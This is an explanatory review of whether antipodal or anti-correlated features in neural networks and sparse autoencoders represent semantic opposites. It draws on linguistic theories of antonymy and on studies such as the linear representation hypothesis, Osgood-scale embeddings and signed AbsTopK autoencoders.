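# Do anti-correlated features in neural networks encode semantic opposition?

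## Features, directions and three kinds of anti-correlation

Interpretability research studies the inner workings of trained neural networks. Much of it tries to find which properties of an input a network represents, and which patterns of numbers inside the network represent them. Researchers often find pairs of properties that seem opposed, either because the two never occur in the same input or because the pattern for one is roughly the negative of the pattern for the other. The obvious interpretation is that such a pair represents opposite meanings, as "hot" and "cold" do, but whether this is correct is unsettled.

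Some anti-correlated pairs look like semantic opposites. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the image model DINOv2, shows pairs of visual concepts whose patterns are almost exact negatives of each other, among them vertical and horizontal lines, and white and black shirts. But a language model could also give opposite patterns to cooking recipes and baseball reports, because hardly any text is both, and nobody would call a recipe the opposite of a baseball report. That example is hypothetical, but *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) shows a similar real one. It describes a component that responds on one side to words like "world", "global" and "international" and on the other to "believe", "think" and "feel", and suggests that the two groups probably share a space "without deeper semantic meaning".

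### Activations, features and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. An image model does the same for small patches of a picture. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) examines two small open language models. In one of them, Pythia-1B, the activation vector has 2,048 entries and can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 2,048 dimensions.

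A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three versions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the third but did not commit to it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) still described satisfying formal definitions as elusive.

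Most work in the area assumes that each feature has a direction, a fixed vector in activation space, and that the activation vector is a weighted sum of these. In the notation of Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, it is

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

where fᵢ is the strength with which feature i is present and wᵢ is its direction. If "French" is present at strength 3 and "is a question" at strength 1, the vector is three times the French direction plus once the question direction. Linear structure of this sort fits many concepts well. It does not fit all of them, and Sharkey and colleagues cite models in which some representations are clearly not linear.

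### What a sparse autoencoder does

Nobody gives the researcher a list of the features or their directions. The usual tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a few entries of a large dictionary. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, set it out in two steps, which in simplified letters are

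f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The first line is the encoder. It takes the dot product of the activation vector x with each row of the matrix E and adds an offset b, which gives one score per dictionary entry. The function σ then sets low scores to zero. The simplest choice of σ is the ReLU, which zeroes every negative score; other versions keep only the few highest scores, or only those above a learned threshold. In all these standard designs, f has no negative entries. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each column of D by the matching entry of f, then adds the results and an offset c to produce x̂, an approximation of x.

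Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make a loss small. In the classic form this is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which raises the loss for every active entry and so pushes training towards solutions in which most entries are zero; λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some designs drop the penalty and use σ to fix the number of active entries. The half-width SAEs of Wieciech and colleagues have 16,384 entries for a space of 2,048 dimensions, and the main comparisons use settings with about 64 entries active on any one token.

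A latent is one entry of the dictionary, together with its activation and its direction (the column of D). Many papers also call latents "features", but a latent is part of the SAE and is at best an estimate of a feature of the network under study. Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE can score well on the usual evaluations while splitting one feature of the network over several latents. They also cite SAEs that scored close to fully trained ones on several of those evaluations even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

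An ordinary SAE latent cannot take negative values, so it can only add its direction to the reconstruction or contribute nothing. If the activations vary both ways along a line, the SAE needs two latents with opposite directions to cover it.

### Firing, direction and effect

People use "anti-correlated" for at least three different relations between features, and a pair can stand in any one of them without the others.

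The literal sense concerns firing: the two features tend to be active on different inputs. The standard measure is the Pearson correlation of their activations over a dataset,

r = cov(a, b) / (sd(a) · sd(b))

that is, the covariance of the two activations divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1. The second sense concerns directions, and its measure is the cosine similarity of the two vectors,

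cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are exactly opposite. An antipodal pair is one with a cosine close to −1. The correlation depends on the data and the cosine on the weights, and no law ties them together.

A small example shows the gap. Three features have directions in a two-dimensional space, and their activations are always 0 or 1. Feature A has the direction (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (−0.96, 0.28). In a text of ten tokens, A fires on tokens 1 to 5, B on tokens 6 to 10, and C on tokens 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

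| Pair | Tokens on which both fire | Activation correlation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| A and C | 4 | +0.6 | −0.96 |
| B and C | 1 | −0.6 | +0.28 |

A and B never fire together but have perpendicular directions, while A and C usually fire together but are nearly antipodal. Training should discourage the arrangement of A and C, because the two almost cancel when both are active, and Elhage and colleagues found that very small networks gave opposite directions to features that never co-occur. In a large network, the link between co-occurrence and direction looks much weaker. *Into the Rabbit Hull* compared how often DINOv2's concepts fire together with how similar their directions are, and found a correlation of 0.28, so one accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in the other. That figure covers all pairs of concepts, so it doesn't show how the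 few antipodal pairs behave.

Correlation can also hide mutual exclusion when features are rare. Suppose two on/off features each fire on a share p of tokens and never on the same one. Their covariance is −p² and each has variance p(1 − p), so r = −p/(1 − p). With p at one half, this is −1. But if 64 of 16,384 latents are active on each token, the average latent fires on about 0.4 percent of tokens, and two such latents that never fire together have a correlation of about −0.004, which is close to the zero expected of independent latents. Exclusion and independence are also hard to tell apart by counting, because two independent latents of that frequency would fire together only about once in 65,000 tokens. Perhaps for this reason, Elhage and colleagues define anti-correlated features by exclusion, as sets in which only one member can be active at a time. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse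 Autoencoders* (2025) relies mainly on normalised pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two latents fire together with how often they would by chance, and which reaches −1 for any pair that never fires together, however rare the latents are.

Whether two features are anti-correlated also depends on the unit of counting. "Hot" and "cold" are different tokens but often appear in the same sentence. *Into the Rabbit Hull* describes "Elsewhere" concepts in DINOv2, one of which fires on the patches of a picture that do not show a rabbit, but only if there is a rabbit somewhere in the picture. It never fires on the same patch as a feature that fires on the rabbit itself, even though the two fire in the same pictures.

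Directions have an ambiguity of their own, since a latent has one vector in the encoder, which detects, and another in the decoder, which writes. Sun and colleagues therefore compute both cosines between a latent and every other latent, multiply them, and keep the highest product. A score near 1 marks a latent with a partner that is opposite in both respects. (A near-duplicate would score just as high, but they checked and did not observe any.)

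In the third kind of anti-correlation, two features have opposite effects on the model's output. To measure this, researchers steer the model by adding a feature's direction to its activations or subtracting it, and record how the output changes. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so two features have opposite effects if the tokens that one makes more likely are the ones the other makes less likely.

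Pushing activations in opposite directions need not have opposite effects on the output, because the layers after the intervention are not linear. When Wieciech and colleagues pushed activations along random directions and then along their exact reverses, the two pushes changed the output in broadly similar ways, because both mainly made the predictions worse. A latent with an antipodal partner may even have no effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) traces one kind of causally inert SAE feature to antipodal geometry combined with an encoder that passes only positive values.

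Semantic opposition is distinct from all three kinds of anti-correlation, which can be calculated without knowing what the features represent. Even together, the three do not establish it. Features for recipes and baseball reports could meet all three criteria without being opposites in meaning. They do not fire together, their directions could have a cosine of −1, and pushing the model towards recipes would make "inning" less likely, while pushing it towards baseball would make "simmer" less likely. Next-token probabilities sum to one, so making one topic's words more likely leaves less probability for other topics' words. To show that two features are opposites in meaning, a researcher has to establish what each responds to and then argue, on grounds other than geometry, that those two things are opposites.

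### Four explanations

There are four main candidate explanations for opposed feature pairs. On the antonymy account, the network represents a scale such as temperature along a single line, and the two features are its ends. On the category account, the features represent mutually exclusive classes, such as French text and German text, and their opposed directions reflect that exclusion, with no scale between the classes. On the competition account, the network has more features than dimensions (superposition), and features that are rarely active together end up at opposite ends of a shared line because they interfere with each other least there, whatever they mean. On the by-product account, the pair comes from the SAE, which needs two non-negative latents to represent a single quantity that can be positive or negative, typically one that is active on a large share of tokens.

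These accounts can be compatible. A network might represent temperature on one line, and an SAE might then split that line into two latents. The antonymy account would then be right about the network, and the by-product account would be right about the latents. They differ on how much one may infer from an opposed pair alone.

### What depends on the answer

Labelling depends most directly on whether antipodal latents have opposite meanings. Researchers name a latent, often with a language model's help, from the inputs that activate it most strongly. Someone who has labelled one latent "formal language" and finds an antipodal partner will be tempted to label the partner "informal language" and interpret its examples accordingly. This shortcut is useful if such pairs usually are opposites, but otherwise it will produce many plausible but wrong labels.

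The same problem arises in steering, where it affects the model's behaviour. Subtracting a "formal" direction might make the model's text casual, but it might only remove the formality, or move the activations towards an unrelated feature that lies in the opposite direction. Reducing a feature and producing its opposite are the same operation only if the feature and its opposite share an axis.

The answer also affects dictionary design. If many pairs are single axes, a signed SAE, whose latents may go negative, could cover both ends with one latent and be as little as half the size. *Into the Rabbit Hull* warns that people should account for antipodal structure when they use cosine similarity to filter, cluster or retrieve data, since a score near −1 may mean that two concepts are closely related.

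Surveys of the field list the problem as open. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) name "anti-correlated feature organization" among the open questions that superposition raises, citing Elhage and colleagues. Sharkey and colleagues make the broader criticism that sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, "leaves feature geometry unexplained". It returns a collection of separate directions, although their arrangement seems to reflect both meaning and function. They say the seriousness of this gap depends on whether understanding a network requires the position of every feature relative to all the others, or only relations between neighbours. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) still calls this geometry "a key problem" because it determines which concepts interfere with which. An antipodal pair is about the simplest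 geometric relation between features, and researchers still dispute how to interpret it.

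## What linguists mean by opposition

Deciding whether two features stand for opposites requires a definition of "opposite". The main distinctions go back to Aristotle, and their modern versions come mainly from John Lyons's *Semantics* (1977), Cruse's *Lexical Semantics* (1986) and Laurence Horn's *A Natural History of Negation* (1989).

### Contraries and complementaries

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015), Aristotle distinguished contradictory statements from contrary ones. "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates isn't wise" are contradictories, so one must be true and the other false. "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates is unwise" are contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false.

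Aristotle also divided pairs of terms by whether they have a middle. Black and white have one, as do good and bad, but odd and even do not. Linguists now usually call the pairs without a middle complementaries, a name that Cruse takes from Lyons. Cruse reserves "antonym" for gradable pairs such as long and short, while many writers use it for opposites of every kind.

Two opposites are contraries if both can be false of the same thing, and complementaries if one must be true when the other is false. "Hot" and "cold" are contraries because soup that is not hot need not be cold. "Dead" and "alive" are complementaries because an animal that is not dead must be alive.

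Complementaries pass the test only within a domain. As Cruse notes, "The table is not dead" does not imply that the table is alive. Features for "dead" and "alive" would therefore both be inactive on most text, and we would see the relation between them only by restricting the count to things that can live or die.

Ordinary speech also makes the test less reliable. "Not happy" usually conveys "rather unhappy", although its literal meaning allows a neutral mood. "Not sad" does not convey "happy" in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this asymmetry to politeness. A language model learns from such usage, so its response to a negated sentence may reflect politeness as well as literal meaning.

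### Why exclusion is not enough

Contraries such as hot and cold cannot both be true of the same thing, but both can be false. The same holds for red and green, since nothing is red all over and green all over, and many things are neither. Red and green are incompatibles, which are members of a larger set of categories that exclude one another. The logical relation between two words is therefore not enough to distinguish contraries from incompatibles.

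The philosopher Peter Geach made a related point about whole statements, which is that a statement has only one contradictory but can have several contraries. The encyclopedia illustrates this with the sentence "I believe that you're telling the truth". The speaker could contradict it in various wordings, but all of them would be true in the same circumstances. It has several contraries, however, since the speaker may believe that you are lying, may be undecided, or may never have thought about it. Similarly, knowing that a feature excludes "red" leaves many things it could represent.

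Two features that never fire together could represent red and green as easily as hot and cold. Calling them opposites requires some further relation between the two meanings.

### One scale or two

For Cruse, that relation is often one of direction. Two bodies move in opposite directions, on his definition, if the speed of one relative to the other equals the sum of their speeds. In vector notation this is

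‖v₁ − v₂‖ = ‖v₁‖ + ‖v₂‖

which, for two moving bodies, holds only if the cosine similarity of v₁ and v₂ is −1. Cruse thinks that many opposites owe their character to this idea, either literally or by extension. Some of them name the two ends of an axis, like attic and cellar, or full and empty. (He calls these "antipodals", but he means a class of words and not a pair of vectors.)

Gradable opposites use their axis in different ways, and Cruse sorts them by how their comparatives behave. Long and short are "polar" because they share one scale, and a short plank can be longer than another short plank. Hot and cold are "equipollent". Calling one iceberg hotter than another is odd because "hotter" suggests that both are hot. Cruse therefore gives hot and cold separate scales that run in opposite directions from a neutral zone. Good and bad fall between these types. A bad exam mark can be better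 than another bad mark, but "How good is your headache?" is strange.

The equipollent layout closely resembles the pair of latents that an ordinary SAE needs to cover both ends of a line. Using two latents would therefore not by itself distort the opposition between hot and cold, but it would distort the one between long and short, because there is only one quantity, length, and "short" means having little of it.

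Whether two opposites share a scale depends on the language as well as on the subject. French speakers told Cruse that they could say it was hot but colder than yesterday, using *chaud* and *froid*, which makes the French pair polar. By his estimate, about one in ten English speakers treats good and bad as polar too. He questioned speakers and students informally, and he presents his wider comparison of languages as tentative. Still, his results suggest that temperature itself does not determine whether the words for its two ends share a scale.

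"Like" and "dislike" behave as "hot" and "cold" do, with a neutral zone between them. But while English has the word "temperature" for the scale that "hot" and "cold" share, it has no neutral way to ask where someone stands between liking and disliking. Cruse could not say whether that gap was significant. If it is, some genuine opposites have no common axis in the language.

### Markedness

The words for the two ends of a scale usually behave differently. "How tall is she?" can be asked about someone of any height, whereas "How short is she?" normally implies that she is short. Linguists call "tall" the unmarked member of the pair and "short" the marked one. The name of the whole scale often comes from the unmarked word, as "length" comes from "long".

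Negative prefixes show the same bias. English has "unhappy", "untrue" and "unkind", but hardly "unsad", "unfalse" or "uncruel". According to the encyclopedia, the prefix suggests that something expected is missing, so a failed comedy can be called unfunny but a successful tragedy cannot.

Word counts often show an imbalance as well. *Good and bad opposites* (Paradis, Willners and Jones, 2009) gives frequencies from the British National Corpus, about 100 million words of British English. "Good" occurs 124,542 times and "bad" 26,204 times, and "strong" is more than four times as common as "weak". But "thin" is slightly more common than "thick", and "small" than "large", so frequency is an unreliable guide to which word is unmarked.

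A network could represent a pair like "tall" and "short" well without two features that mirror each other. A feature that responds to the word "tall" would also fire on neutral uses such as "four feet tall", which gives a height without calling anyone tall. "Short" has fewer neutral uses, so the two features may fire at different rates. That difference is not evidence against opposition.

### Converses and reversives

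Some opposites, such as buy and sell, do not exclude each other. They are converses, which describe one relation from its two sides. The test is to swap the participants: if Ann sold the house to Ben, then Ben bought the house from Ann, and the reverse also holds. Both words are true of the same event, so features for buying and selling should often be active together, and a search for anti-correlated features would miss them. Above and below are also converses, but they exclude each other once the order of the participants is fixed, because a lamp that is above a table is not below it.

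Reversives are verbs for changes in opposite directions. Cruse's simplest examples are spatial, such as rise and fall or enter and leave. Tie and untie are also reversives. Tying takes a shoelace from loose to fastened, and untying takes it back. A lace cannot undergo both changes at once, but it can undergo neither, so "she is not tying it" does not imply that she is untying it. The two verbs also presuppose different starting points, since only a tied lace can be untied.

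Of these types, reversives such as "tie" and "untie" give the clearest reason to expect opposite vectors. If a network represents the loose state by a and the fastened state by b, the change from loose to fastened is b − a, and the reverse change is a − b. These two vectors have a cosine of −1 whenever a and b differ. This argument applies only to a feature that represents the change alone. "Tie" and "untie" also have much in common (laces, fingers, knots), and a feature that included the common part would not be exactly opposite to its counterpart.

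### Minimal difference

These tests sort pairs into types but don't explain why "bad" is the opposite of "good" and "mediocre" is not. In *Semantic Relations and the Lexicon* (2003), the linguist Murphy uses a single principle, "minimal relevant difference in context", to derive opposition, synonymy and the other relations between words that could replace one another. On this account, opposites share every property that matters in the context except one. "Hot" and "cold" both describe temperatures well away from the middle, and differ only in which side they are on. "Cold" and "baseball" differ in too many ways to be opposites.

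A word's opposite can change with context. The opposite of "dry" is "wet" for a towel and "sweet" for a wine. *Antonyms as Lexical Constructions* (2006) therefore argues against a mental dictionary that gives each word a fixed opposite, because it would need a separate sense of the word for every pairing.

Minimal difference has a geometric consequence that is easy to miss. Suppose a network represents "hot" as s + d and "cold" as s − d, where s is everything they share and d, perpendicular to s, is the difference. Then

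cos(hot, cold) = (‖s‖² − ‖d‖²) / (‖s‖² + ‖d‖²)

If the shared part s is three times as long as d, the cosine is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8, so the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The cosine reaches −1 only if there is no shared part. A network could therefore represent the opposition faithfully and still give opposites similar vectors, a familiar pattern in word embeddings, the vectors that models assign to whole words. An antipodal pair should appear only where separate features represent d alone, or after a researcher has subtracted s.

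According to Paradis and colleagues, the psychologist Douglas Herrmann and three co-authors proposed stricter conditions in 1986. They said that good opposites lie on one clear dimension, on opposite sides of its midpoint and equally far from it. "Cool" and "cold" fail because they are on the same side. Herrmann's group also required the dimension to concern what the words denote rather than their connotations. Most of these conditions can be restated directly in terms of vectors, so they are more useful for checking a network than a judgement that two words are opposites.

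### Opposites by convention

Minimal difference does not fully explain how people treat opposites. "Big" and "little" are a familiar pair, as are "large" and "small", but "large" and "little" sound badly matched even though "large" means nearly the same as "big". Murphy therefore writes in *Antonymy and contrast* (2009, the online edition of a chapter from the 2003 book) that opposition may be a relation among words as much as among concepts.

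WordNet, a lexical database built at Princeton, links "wet" and "dry" directly as a pair of words and gives their near-synonyms only indirect opposites. For example, "soggy" is opposed to "arid" because "soggy" is similar to "wet" and "arid" is similar to "dry". The scheme requires every central adjective to have a partner, so WordNet includes "unangry" as the opposite of "angry", which had none.

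Gregory Murphy (a different Murphy) and Jane Andrew criticised this scheme in 1993, in work that Paradis and colleagues summarise. If two words are opposites because they often occur together, then "table" and "chair" should be opposites. And if they occur together because memory already links them as opposites, the explanation is circular. They also asked people for the opposites of 14 adjectives, both alone and combined with a noun. The answers differed, which suggests that people work out the opposite from the meaning.

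Paradis and colleagues tested a position between these two, that a small core of pairs is fixed by convention and all others form a gradient. They picked seven scales, such as speed and merit, and the pair they considered the best opposites on each, and then took further pairs from the British National Corpus and from Herrmann's list. Fifty native English speakers rated 53 pairs as opposites on a scale of eleven boxes. (The question was "How good is X–Y as a pair of opposites?", because "How bad" would have presupposed badness.)

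The eight pairs classed in advance as conventional opposites averaged 10.63. The other opposites averaged 7.66, synonyms 1.63 and unrelated words 1.77. People disagreed far more about the other opposites, with a standard deviation of 3.23 against 1.20 for the conventional pairs. All the group differences were significant except that between synonyms and unrelated words.

It is less clear whether the core has a sharp edge. The lowest-rated conventional pair, ugly and beautiful, scored 10.30, and the highest-rated of the other pairs, evil and good, scored 10.24. From there the ratings fall to 3.00 for mediocre and bad. The individual scores look more like a gradient than a core set apart by a gap. The core pairs' high average is unsurprising, since the researchers chose them partly by their own intuition.

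A separate group of 50 speakers wrote the best opposite for each of 85 words. All 50 answered "good" for "bad", but for "good", 42 wrote "bad" and 8 wrote "evil". They gave 29 different answers for "calm". Many words evidently have no single opposite, and a reader would learn little about a latent from a label such as "the opposite of calm".

Pastena and Lenci (2016), in *Antonymy and Canonicity*, found support for the view that some pairs become conventional because their words lie on a simple and salient dimension, but they concluded that the words' patterns of use also contribute. A language model has access to both kinds of information. In principle it could link "large" to "small" as a pair of words without placing them at the ends of a scale of size.

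### Opposites share sentences

Charles and Miller (1989), in *Contexts of antonymous adjectives*, used a sorting task to compare the contexts in which direct opposites appear, and found those contexts easy to tell apart. They argued that people cannot be learning the pairs by noticing that one word can replace the other, and proposed that people learn them because the two words occur relatively often in the same sentence. John Justeson and Slava Katz reported in 1991 that established pairs do share sentences more often than chance predicts, which is surprising if one thinks of opposites as excluding each other.

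Paradis and colleagues repeated the count for their seven pairs in the British National Corpus. Their program computed how many sentences would contain both words if all the words in the corpus were scattered at random, allowing for differences in sentence length.

| Pair | Sentences with both | Expected by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong, weak | 455 | 22.1 | 21 |
| thick, thin | 130 | 7.1 | 18 |
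| slow, fast | 163 | 9.7 | 17 |
| dark, light | 402 | 40.0 | 10 |
| narrow, wide | 191 | 22.4 | 8.5 |
| large, small | 3,642 | 612.0 | 6.0 |
| bad, good | 1,957 | 816.1 | 2.4 |

The ratios are large, but only a small share of each word's uses are in sentences that also contain its opposite. "Slow" occurs 5,760 times, so fewer than 3 percent of its uses have "fast" in the same sentence. If we treat each word as present or absent in a sentence, the activation correlation is roughly +0.02 for slow and fast and +0.06 for large and small. These values are close to zero but positive, whereas a simple idea of opposition would predict negative ones.

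Words that are not opposites can share more sentences than expected, too. Paradis and colleagues also searched for every pairing of the near-synonyms on each scale, a total of 68,364 counting both orders. "Boring" and "dull" shared 17 sentences against 0.8 expected, a higher ratio than that of "slow" and "fast". Even "dense" and "hot", which have no obvious relation, shared 15 against 2.5 expected. Opposites have higher raw counts, and "slow" and "fast" shared more sentences than any other pair on the speed scale. Later work by Paradis and others reports similar results for established pairs in Swedish and Dutch.

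Several linguists, including Steven Jones, a co-author of the 2009 study, examined where opposites occur together. In written and spoken corpora, they appear in frames such as "more X than Y", "X rather than Y" and "the difference between X and Y". Most of these frames contrast two things or two possibilities. For example, a sentence can contain both "fast" and "slow" because it describes two trains, one fast and the other slow, even though neither train is both.

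Whether features for two opposites exclude each other depends on what they represent. Features that represent the same thing as fast and as slow should never be active together. Features for the mention of "fast" and "slow" might be, because a language model can carry information forward from earlier words and may have to retain both after "fast or slow". Exactly opposite directions would be a poor choice for these features because they would cancel. Features for recipes and baseball reports carry little of this risk because the topics seldom appear in the same text. If networks give opposite directions to features that rarely occur together, as Elhage and colleagues found in very small networks, unrelated topics are in some ways better candidates than hot and cold.

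### What a faithful representation would look like

The table below lists the patterns to expect if a network represented each kind of pair faithfully. These patterns are derived from the definitions, not measured in networks. "Firing" refers to features that describe one thing or event at a time, and "directions" refers to what remains after subtracting whatever the members share. Three or more incompatibles cannot all have directions opposite to one another. If k directions are equally far apart, the lowest cosine they can all have with one another is −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three directions and −0.1 for eleven.

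| Kind of pair | Expected firing | Expected directions |
|---|---|---|
| Contraries with a scale each (hot, cold) | Never together; both inactive in the neutral zone | Opposite |
| Contraries on one scale (long, short) | Strong "long" goes with weak "short"; "long" also active in neutral uses | A single direction for length; opposite only if the network measures from a typical value |
| Complementaries (dead, alive) | Exactly one active within the domain, neither outside it | Opposite, or a single direction whose absence stands for the other member |
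| Converses (buy, sell) | Together, on the same event | Similar for the event; opposite only for who plays which part |
| Reversives (tie, untie) | Never at the same moment, but often one after the other | Opposite for the change itself |
| Incompatibles (red, green, blue) | At most one active; all may be inactive | Spread apart, with cosines no lower than −1/(k − 1) if evenly spaced |

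## The case that opposite directions encode opposite meanings

On the antonymy account, the two features in an antipodal pair represent opposite ends of one scale, such as temperature. The network would store one number instead of two, with the sign giving the side of the scale and the size giving the degree. Whatever the network learned about one end would also apply, reversed, to the other. For example, if a negative temperature value makes "ice" more likely as the next word, a positive value makes it less likely without further learning.

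### Directions from word pairs

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) gave the idea a formal version in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. Their hypothesis concerns binary concepts, which have two values, such as male and female. It relies on counterfactual pairs, that is, words that differ in the concept and ideally in nothing else, such as "king" and "queen". At its last layer, a language model has a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ for each token it could output, and these are related by

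log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ_queen − γ_king)

Moving λ along the difference vector raises the odds of "queen" over "king", and the reverse move lowers them by the same factor. This is true of any two tokens, even unrelated ones such as "queen" and "gearbox", because of how the model computes probabilities. The hypothesis adds that the differences for other male–female pairs point the same way. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) formalizes this by requiring every such difference to be a positive multiple of one vector u. Then u represents the change from male to female, and −u represents the change from female to male.

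In practice, researchers estimate u by averaging the differences over many pairs. Comparing it with the directions of other concepts is harder, because one can transform all the γ vectors with an invertible matrix, and λ with a compensating one, without altering any prediction. The cosines do change. Park and colleagues settle the matter with a "causal" inner product,

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Σ⁻¹ γ′

where Σ is the covariance of the output vectors over the vocabulary. Under it, concepts that can vary independently should be perpendicular. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cautions that this rescaling can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular, and that the formulation covers only the last layer. Exact opposites escape the difficulty. If v = −u, then Av = −Au for every matrix A, so a cosine of −1 does not depend on the choice of inner product, whereas a cosine of 0 does.

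Newer models give similar results. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. It estimated each direction from all but one of its word pairs, projected the remaining pair onto that direction, and repeated this for every pair. The projected differences between random words centred on zero, while those between counterfactual pairs were mostly positive. Male–female gave one of the cleanest separations. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) removed the restriction to single-token words (some models split "princess" into "prin" and "cess") by taking differences between activations in LLaMA models.

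But most of the directions that Marinov and colleagues tested were for the 28 pairings of eight languages. Languages are not opposites of one another, yet most of these directions also fitted the word pairs left out of the estimate. A shared direction therefore shows that a model represents some difference consistently, but that difference need not be opposition.

A binary concept also has no degrees. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the direction encodes which attribute is meant but not how strong it is, since any positive multiple of the direction has the same qualitative effect. We would need a different kind of evidence to show that networks represent scales, such as one that runs from hot through lukewarm to cold.

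### Osgood's scales in language models

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales between two opposites, such as warm–cold, soft–hard and ugly–beautiful, a method called the semantic differential. People can place almost any word on almost any of these scales, even where the literal meaning doesn't apply, and their ratings on different scales are correlated. For example, if they rate something as soft, they tend to rate it as kind too. Across hundreds of words and dozens of scales, three dimensions captured much of the variation: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). The same three dimensions appeared in many countries.

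In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) looked for this structure in the embedding matrix, the table of vectors a model uses to represent tokens before its first layer. Their main results are for the 1-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters showed similar but somewhat weaker patterns.

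The human ratings came from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. After dropping words that were not single tokens and scales that were unsuitable, Kozlowski and colleagues had 301 words on 28 scales, with about 24 people rating each word on each scale. For the model's version of a scale, they took ten pairs of antonyms and averaged the differences, each scaled to length 1:

d = (1/10) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻) / ‖a⁺ − a⁻‖

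Here a⁺ and a⁻ are the vectors of the two antonyms in a pair. The cosine similarity between a word's vector and d gives the word's position on the scale.

These positions correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale, so the embeddings account for about a tenth to a half of the variation in the ratings. That is a good match for a method that uses only the input embeddings and never the ratings. The relations between the scales matched more closely. Two scales whose directions had a high cosine similarity in Gemma-3-12B also tended to have correlated human ratings, and the two measures correlated at 0.76 across all pairs of scales.

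As with people, a few dimensions accounted for much of the variation. Three principal components (the three perpendicular directions that capture the most variance) kept 40 to 55 percent of the variance in the words' positions on the 28 scales. If the scales had been unrelated, three components would have kept about 11 percent. The first component was evaluation and the third was roughly activity. Kozlowski and colleagues call the second "vibrancy", with "plain" and "base" at one end and "spicy" and "fiery" at the other, and it does not match Osgood's potency.

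They then moved words along one scale and measured the effect on the others. For each word, they added or subtracted the scale's direction, scaled to 35 percent of the length of the word's vector, and then rescaled the result to the vector's original length. They then asked the model whether it associated the word more with, for example, "kind" or "cruel". Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to call winter kind. These side effects grew in proportion to the cosine between the two scales. In the smallest model, the most closely aligned scales shifted each other's answers by about 10 percentage points on average. The effects in the larger models were smaller but still clear.

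Geometry explains some of that proportionality. A step of length s along one direction moves a vector by s·cos(θ) along another at angle θ, so a step of 0.35 along a scale with a cosine of 0.3 to the target moves the word by about 0.1 along the target. The experiment also shows that the model's answers follow this movement, even though many non-linear layers lie between the vector and the answers.

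Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that the overlap between scales reflects meaning rather than crowding. When they applied the rescaling of Park and colleagues, which removes correlations between directions, the match with human ratings fell by about 20 percent. This is the best evidence for the antonymy account in language models described here so far, but it concerns directions that the researchers built from antonyms rather than pairs of features that emerged from dictionary learning.

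### One axis, two latents

The argument for signed SAEs in *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) starts from a model that represents a concept such as gender along one direction, with a positive coefficient for one value and a negative coefficient for the other. A standard SAE needs two latents to represent both values and loses one of them if it has only one latent. If networks contain many of these two-sided axes, standard SAEs should contain many antipodal pairs of latents, and each pair should represent the two halves of one concept.

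Their remedy changes only the function that decides which latents are active. A TopK SAE keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, as well as any negative score. AbsTopK keeps the k scores that are largest in absolute value, with their signs:

AbsTopK(u)ᵢ = uᵢ if |uᵢ| is among the k largest, and 0 otherwise

When k = 2 and the scores are 3, −4, 1 and 2, TopK keeps 3 and 2, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −4. Zhu and colleagues derive both rules from the problem of finding the vector closest to u with at most k non-zero entries. The solution is AbsTopK, or TopK if the entries must also be non-negative. Older work on sparse coding did not require non-negative entries, so AbsTopK returns to earlier practice in this respect.

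Zhu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a latent that takes positive values on "man" and negative values on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. They also compare AbsTopK with TopK and with JumpReLU (which keeps scores above a threshold) on GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-4B. They report that AbsTopK has lower reconstruction error at most levels of sparsity. On six tasks, each tested at two layers of each model, AbsTopK has the best score in 40 of 48 comparisons, ties in one and loses seven. This is a strong result, though weaker than their claim that AbsTopK wins across the whole suite.

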